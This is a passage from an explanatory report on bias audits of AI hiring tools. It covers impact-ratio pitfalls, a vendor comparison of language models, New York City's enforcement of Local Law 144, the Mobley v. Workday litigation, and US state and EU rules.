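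All the low ratios in the larger collection came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

Published ratios probably look better than those of hiring tools in general, because an employer that sees a bad result can stop using the tool, change how recruiters use it so that the law no longer applies, or not publish. Stopping use of the tool would be a success for the law, but readers can't tell from the published figures which of these an employer did.

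An auditor may use invented "test data" if an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of the audit reports were based on it. In one case, the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores give every group a similar ratio whatever the actual tool does.

Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but not necessarily the employer's own. The law allows a vendor to combine data from many customers, and an employer can rely on the result even if it contributed few or none of the applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses. This may be legal, but a JetBlue applicant would learn little from the report about the company's own hiring.

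Basic errors and omissions were common too. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, as the law requires. For 62%, the researchers could not tell which job the employer used the tool for.

### How averages can hide a gap or create one

Combining results from different jobs can make a biased tool look fair. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers in the pymetrics study, gave the example of a model that selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). The table adds numbers to her example, with men and women as the groups.

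| Jobs (illustration) | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 400 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 0.67 |
| Finance | 600 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1.00 |

Combining results from different jobs can also make a fair tool look biased. Suppose one employer advances 50% of its applicants and another advances 10%, and both treat men and women alike. If 800 men and 200 women apply to the first, and 200 men and 800 women apply to the second, then 42% of the men and 18% of the women advance overall. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.43, only because more women applied to the employer that was harder to get into.

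The first problem occurred in the pymetrics data described earlier. Bommasani and colleagues found that even grouping positions by occupation hid the low ratios at individual positions in every occupation except architecture and engineering. If the positions that failed had had the same recommendation rate for every group as for the most-selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have been recommended.

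The researchers therefore recommend auditing each position separately. They note that the city's own example of a vendor audit appears to merge all the data, across positions and even employers. Separate audits produce more false alarms, though, because they involve fewer applicants and more comparisons. For Black applicants, 17.6% of positions failed before the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and 10.6% afterwards.

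*Applied and Filtered* (2026) describes a similar problem at Barcelona's public employment agency. Women made up 51.5% of the people who registered and 49.8% of those hired, an impact ratio of about 0.93. That difference was not statistically significant, but there were significant gaps between the sexes in who was shortlisted for mid-salary jobs (a ratio of 0.79) and full-time jobs (0.76). The paper argues that an audit under New York's Local Law 144 would have missed these gaps. It probably would have if the auditor had merged all the jobs, but the law's audits measure the tool's own selections, so the auditor would at least have examined the shortlist and not only who was hired.

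### Applicants with no recorded race or sex

Applicants don't have to state their race or sex, and many don't. Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83% lacked this information for some applicants, and several lacked it for well over half. The law requires the employer to publish how many applicants have missing information, but the auditor leaves those applicants out of the ratios.

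To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that a group could have had. If *a* members of the group applied, *s* of them advanced, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, then:

*s* / (*a* + *x*) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*)

Suppose 200 of 400 men (50%) and 180 of 400 women (45%) advance, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.90, and the sex of another 100 applicants is unknown. If those 100 were all women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 180/500, or 36%, and the ratio would fall to 0.72. If they were all women and all advanced, the women's rate would be 56%, above the men's 50%.

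In 70% of the cases where the calculation was possible, the ratio could have been below 0.8, though the researchers acknowledge that this figure rests on extreme assumptions. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, it fell to 28%. That is still a lot of uncertainty for audits that some auditors describe as "passed". Employers could reduce it by publishing how often applicants with no recorded group advanced, but the law doesn't require them to.

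### Other things the audits leave out

The law requires results only for race and sex, not for disability, age, pregnancy or religion, and nearly every published audit reported only what the law requires. Such an audit would not show GPT-4's low rankings for CVs with disability-related awards, or the language models' tendency to exclude older candidates.

An impact ratio also does not measure job performance. Charlotte Burrows, the former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the question under civil rights law for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" In a large audit under Local Law 144, a valid test of a necessary skill could do badly, while the random screener mentioned earlier would do well. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell from their own data whether pymetrics's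 games identified good employees, or whether a less discriminatory method would have worked as well.

### A vendor's comparison with chat models

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) did combine impact ratios with a measure of accuracy, but everyone who wrote it worked for Eightfold, which sells the hiring model that came out best. The study compared that model, Match Score, with nine language models on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024, drawn from the data behind Eightfold's bias audit. Software first removed names and other personal details from the résumés.

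Accuracy in the table is the chance that a model scored a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one, and random guessing would give 0.50. Candidates counted as successful if they reached an on-site interview, received an offer or were hired. The other columns give the lowest impact ratio for any group.

| Model | Accuracy | Sex | Race | Race and sex combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
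| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Match Score had the best accuracy and the smallest racial gaps, so on these data the company did not have to choose between them. But Match Score had been trained on earlier hiring data, while the language models received only a general prompt. Recruiters may also have seen its scores when they decided whom to interview, since the candidates came from an audit of Eightfold's own tool. If they did, its measured accuracy partly reflects its influence on their decisions.

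The low ratios for the chat models can be consistent with the paired audits, which mostly found small gaps between Black and white applicants, because the ratios can compare other groups. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.77 compares Native American applicants, 59.3% of whom passed, with Asian applicants, 76.6% of whom passed. The rates for Black and white applicants were 65.9% and 68.5%, a ratio of 0.96. The 0.77 also had a margin of error of about 0.07 in either direction, so the true ratio could be above the threshold.

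These were real people with different qualifications who had applied for different jobs, and the models never saw their names. The gaps could come from proxies in the résumés or from differences in experience that matter for the work. Anzenberg and colleagues attribute them to bias in the language models, but an outcome audit alone can't establish that.

The results also suggest that missing data can matter a lot. GPT-4o passed 64.4% of Native American women and 61.2% of Native American men, but only 59.3% of Native American applicants overall. The overall rate can be lower than both only if it includes other people, presumably applicants who stated their race but not their sex and who passed at a lower rate.

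### How the city has enforced the law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mostly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective".

The department had checked 32 companies with published bias audits and found one problem. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as audit quality, the auditor's independence and whether the employer had posted the results properly. One company could account for several of these, so the figure doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 broke the law. The review also started with companies that had published audits, so it provides no information about those that hadn't.

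When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were following the law.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an account from DCI Consulting, which conducts these audits. The department promised to direct complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and check whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller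 had identified.

Enforcement may have become stricter since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies from November, describes a more aggressive department under Sam Levine, who became commissioner early in the year, with more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, but doesn't change the rules for bias audits.

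Stricter enforcement would probably lead more employers to publish audits. It would do less to improve what the audits measure, because the rules allow auditors to combine data from several employers, use the median score as the cut-off and leave out everyone whose race or sex is unknown.

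## Who is legally responsible when a hiring tool discriminates?

In the United States, an employer is responsible for discrimination in its hiring even if the cause is software it bought. The law is less settled on whether the vendor is also responsible. The leading test case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal judge has let job applicants sue Workday, a vendor, directly, though no court has found that its tools discriminate. Newer state laws mostly require employers to tell people about the software, and few rules anywhere require testing.

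### Why applicants rarely sue

The employer makes the hiring decision but often can't see how the software scores people. The vendor can see how, but can say that it rejected nobody. The applicant sees only a rejection and may not know that the employer or its vendor used AI. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters story, reports few lawsuits over these tools and says experts see applicants not knowing that AI was used as one possible reason.

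The EEOC holds employers liable for their vendors' mistakes, according to a lawyer quoted in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). But an applicant rejected by 100 employers would need to sue each one separately, with one rejection as evidence each time. Suing the vendor brings all the rejections into one case.

### The complaint and the agent ruling

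Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer had turned him down. His résumé lists his graduation in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically Black college, which suggests his race and age. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour. Another company rejected him while he was already doing similar work there on contract.

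A rejection in the middle of the night suggests that a computer made the decision, but not that it discriminated. A simple rule about licences could reject someone just as quickly.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint against Workday in January 2024. According to *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*, a summary by the law firm Proskauer, he had not given enough facts to show that Workday was an "employment agency", one of the kinds of organisation that federal discrimination law covers. He tried again, this time arguing that Workday was an agent of the employers.

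In July 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the theory that a hiring software vendor can be liable for discrimination as an agent of the employers that use its software. The federal discrimination laws on race, sex, age and disability define an employer to include "any agent" of one. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had given its software a job that employers traditionally do themselves, rejecting candidates or advancing them to an interview. Workday can be liable as an agent if that allegation is true.

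Workday cited an earlier appeals court decision that workers cannot sue individual supervisors as agents. Lin replied that the reasons for that decision did not apply to Workday. The earlier court had wanted to protect people with limited resources, and it thought employers already controlled their supervisors closely.

She also described a gap that would exist without agent liability. In her example, a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who use it don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer agreed that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer would require the employer to know. If applicants couldn't sue the vendor either, it appeared that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

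In the same ruling, Lin again rejected the theory that Workday is an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it finds workers for employers. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, leaving only his disparate impact claims. Under the ruling, a vendor is not liable as an agent if its software only applies criteria that the employer chose, because the software then works like a spreadsheet. On that reasoning, a vendor would probably not be liable for running an employer's filter for six-month employment gaps, although the employer could be.

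### The age collective

In May 2025, Lin let Mobley invite other applicants to join his age claim. The federal age discrimination law lets people with similar claims sue together in a collective action, but each person has to opt in. A class action usually covers everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) defines who can join. A member must be at least 40 and have applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020. Three other things must also be true:

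- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received that result, or Workday rejected the application automatically.

The second condition is hard to apply. Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature, for example, compares a résumé with the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A "low" could count as a refusal to recommend, but it is unclear whether a "good" would. Lin told the two sides to work out a definition.

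Workday objected that employers choose which features to turn on and that the effects could differ between them. Lin answered that most large disparate-impact cases involve such differences, and that statistics can still show a net effect. The differences between positions in the pymetrics study suggest Workday's factual point is plausible. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools incorporate pymetrics, but Workday said the feature in question only connects employers to other companies' AI. A convincing net figure would also have to account for which jobs older people applied for.

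Applicants who want the court to stop a discriminatory practice need to show that they could not compete on equal terms and that they intend to apply through Workday again. They don't have to show that they would have got the job, though their qualifications could matter if they seek compensation.

More than 15,000 people have joined the collective. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period, and that hundreds of millions of people might join. The 1.1 billion figure includes every rejection, regardless of the applicant's age or whether AI had scored the application, so it can make the collective seem larger than it is.

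Lin applied a lenient test at this stage, asking little more than whether the allegations were plausible. In a statement reported by KEYT, Workday said the ruling "relies on allegations, not evidence", which is a fair description.

### The rulings of 2026

In March 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the age law doesn't allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have ruled that it doesn't allow them, HR Dive (2026) reported. Those courts cover states such as Illinois and Florida, so the same claim could fail there. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

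On June 22, 2026, Lin ruled on the applicants' latest version of the complaint. Most importantly, she decided that California's discrimination law can protect people who live and apply for jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under this law a vendor is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. The applicants therefore don't have to prove that any particular employer broke the law.

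Lin also allowed a disability claim by Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma. Hughes alleges that the software can detect proxies for illness, such as medical leave and gaps in employment. Lin had dismissed the claim in March because it included no facts about how the tools did this.

Maatman and colleagues explain that Lin removed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it. HR Dive described this as throwing out "a race-based disparate impact claim", which could mistakenly suggest that race was no longer part of the case.

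| Claim against Workday | Position after June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Disparate impact on Black applicants | Continues |
| Disparate impact on women | Continues |
| Disparate impact on applicants over 40 | Continues, with the collective |
| Disparate impact on disabled applicants | Continues |
| Race, sex and age claims under California law | Continue |
| Disparate impact on Asian American applicants | Dismissed on procedural grounds |
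| Workday's use of the tools to hire its own staff | Dismissed on procedural grounds |
| Intentional discrimination | Dismissed in 2024 |

None of these rulings decided whether the tools discriminate.

### Workday's defence

Workday says that the claims are false, that its customers control their own hiring, and that its tools use only applicants' qualifications, not their race, age or disability. The last point would be a good defense against a claim of disparate treatment but a weaker one against a claim of disparate impact, because a graduation year can act as a proxy for age.

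On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse the applicants' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), an article by the small news site Bot Mutiny based on the filings, reports that Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday also says that two companies built the three disputed features using different data, and that each customer turns them on and configures them separately. One of the companies is presumably HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024.

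Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people. If true, this is a serious problem for the applicants, because the collective includes only people the AI assessed. But Workday hosts the application data and has acknowledged that it can see which customers enabled the features, so the records could settle much of the question.

To win a disparate-impact claim, the applicants have to identify a specific practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. According to Workday, their statistical expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on whether the software caused the rejections.

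Finally, Workday says the applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and nearly 500 that did not. This is weak evidence by itself, since most applications to any employer end that way. It would be more useful to compare how often each group of employers advances older and younger applicants. Suppose that employers with the features off advance 11% of older applicants and 12% of younger ones, an impact ratio of 0.92, while employers with the features on advance 8% and 12%, a ratio of 0.67. The software would then be a plausible cause of the lower ratio. If the ratio were 0.67 in both groups, the cause would more likely be the employers or differences between the applicants. Even this comparison could mislead, because employers that turn the features on may also differ in other ways.

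Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, and will examine the evidence more strictly than she did in 2025. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually, but few people would pay for a lawyer and a statistician to contest a single rejection.

### Consumer-reporting law

In January 2026, job applicants filed *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* in California against the company that sells Match Score. They allege that Eightfold gathered personal information about them from unverified outside sources, without their knowledge or consent, and used it to rank them by "likelihood of success". The applicants don't need to prove a gap between groups to make this claim.

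They rely on laws written for credit reports and background checks. Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that buys such a report must tell the applicant and get permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must give them a copy, and they can dispute errors. The main legal question is whether a score like Eightfold's counts as this kind of report.

If it does, applicants would gain a practical way to see and challenge the information the software used. That would help someone whose profile listed the wrong job, whatever their race or sex. It would help much less when a biased model used correct information, because applicants could not compare their own files with anyone else's.

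### What the 2025 executive order changed

The federal government supported Mobley at first. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC backed him against Workday's attempt to end the case, citing guidance on hiring software that the agency later deleted. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to make disparate-impact enforcement a low priority.

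The order did not repeal any statute, so applicants can still sue. Lin let disparate-impact claims go ahead in March and June 2026, after Trump had signed the order. An applicant usually has to file a complaint with the EEOC first, but can go to court even if the agency does nothing.

Applicants lose an investigator with legal powers and a public budget. This loss matters more when software discriminates than when a manager does so openly, because only the employer and vendor hold the records that contain the evidence.

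### State laws

Since January 1, 2026, it has been a civil rights violation in Illinois for an employer to use AI that has the effect of discriminating in employment decisions. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that the law also forbids employers from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group and requires them to notify employees when they use AI for purposes such as hiring. The law doesn't require a bias audit. As of June 2026, the state had postponed its rules on when and how employers must give notice.

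California's Civil Rights Council took a similar approach in regulations that took effect in October 2025. The regulations apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated decision systems and require employers to keep the related records for four years. Employers don't have to test for bias, but a court can consider whether they did and how well. The record-keeping rule could matter most in a case like Mobley's, where the two sides disagree about whether the software scored people at all.

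Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since October 1, 2026, under Connecticut's SB 5, which takes effect in stages, employers cannot defend against a discrimination claim by saying they used an automated tool. The rule probably changes less than it seems to, since employers were already responsible for work they delegated. It doesn't make employers liable merely for using AI, and evidence of bias testing can count in their favour.

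From October 1, 2027, Connecticut employers must also tell applicants the tool's trade name and purpose, what personal data it analyses and where that data came from. The duty applies when the tool's output is a substantial factor in the decision. This test should cover more employers than the one in New York City's Local Law 144. Legislators dropped an earlier proposal that would have made employers give the main reasons for a rejection.

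Colorado passed a more ambitious law in 2024 that would have required employers to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination by high-risk AI. The state delayed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189. Mills describes reasonable care as the current standard but doesn't clearly separate the two acts, so the description may apply only to the old one.

### How the European Union divides the duties

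The EU's AI Act classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. It assigns duties to vendors and employers in advance, whereas American courts are deciding after the fact, in *Mobley*, who was responsible. A vendor must manage risks, check its data for possible bias, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. An employer must assign competent people to oversee the system and tell applicants that it uses it. The Act also gives people a right to have the system's role explained in certain decisions that significantly affect them.

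The EU postponed these high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, in an amendment that came into force in July 2026. European and national discrimination law already applies, and it will remain the main basis for an applicant's claim after that date because the AI Act relies mostly on regulators and fines.

| Rules | Bias testing | Notice that AI is in use | Reasons for the result | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
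| US federal discrimination law | Not required | Not required | Not required | Employer, and possibly the vendor as its agent |
| Illinois | Not required | Required, details pending | Not required | Employer, for discriminatory effects |
| California civil rights rules | Not required, but counts as evidence | Not required | Not required | Employer, and the vendor for its own conduct |
| Connecticut | Not required, but counts as evidence | From October 2027 | Not required | Employer, with no defence that a tool decided |
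| New York City | Yearly audit | Required | Not required | Fines on the employer |
| EU AI Act | Vendor must check for bias, from December 2027 | From December 2027 | Explanation on request in some cases | Fines on the vendor or employer |

Applicants who receive notice know that there may be something to challenge, but not whether the software treats groups differently. Of the American rules in the table, only New York City's require employers to publish results by group. Those results don't cover age, so they would not have helped Mobley's collective.
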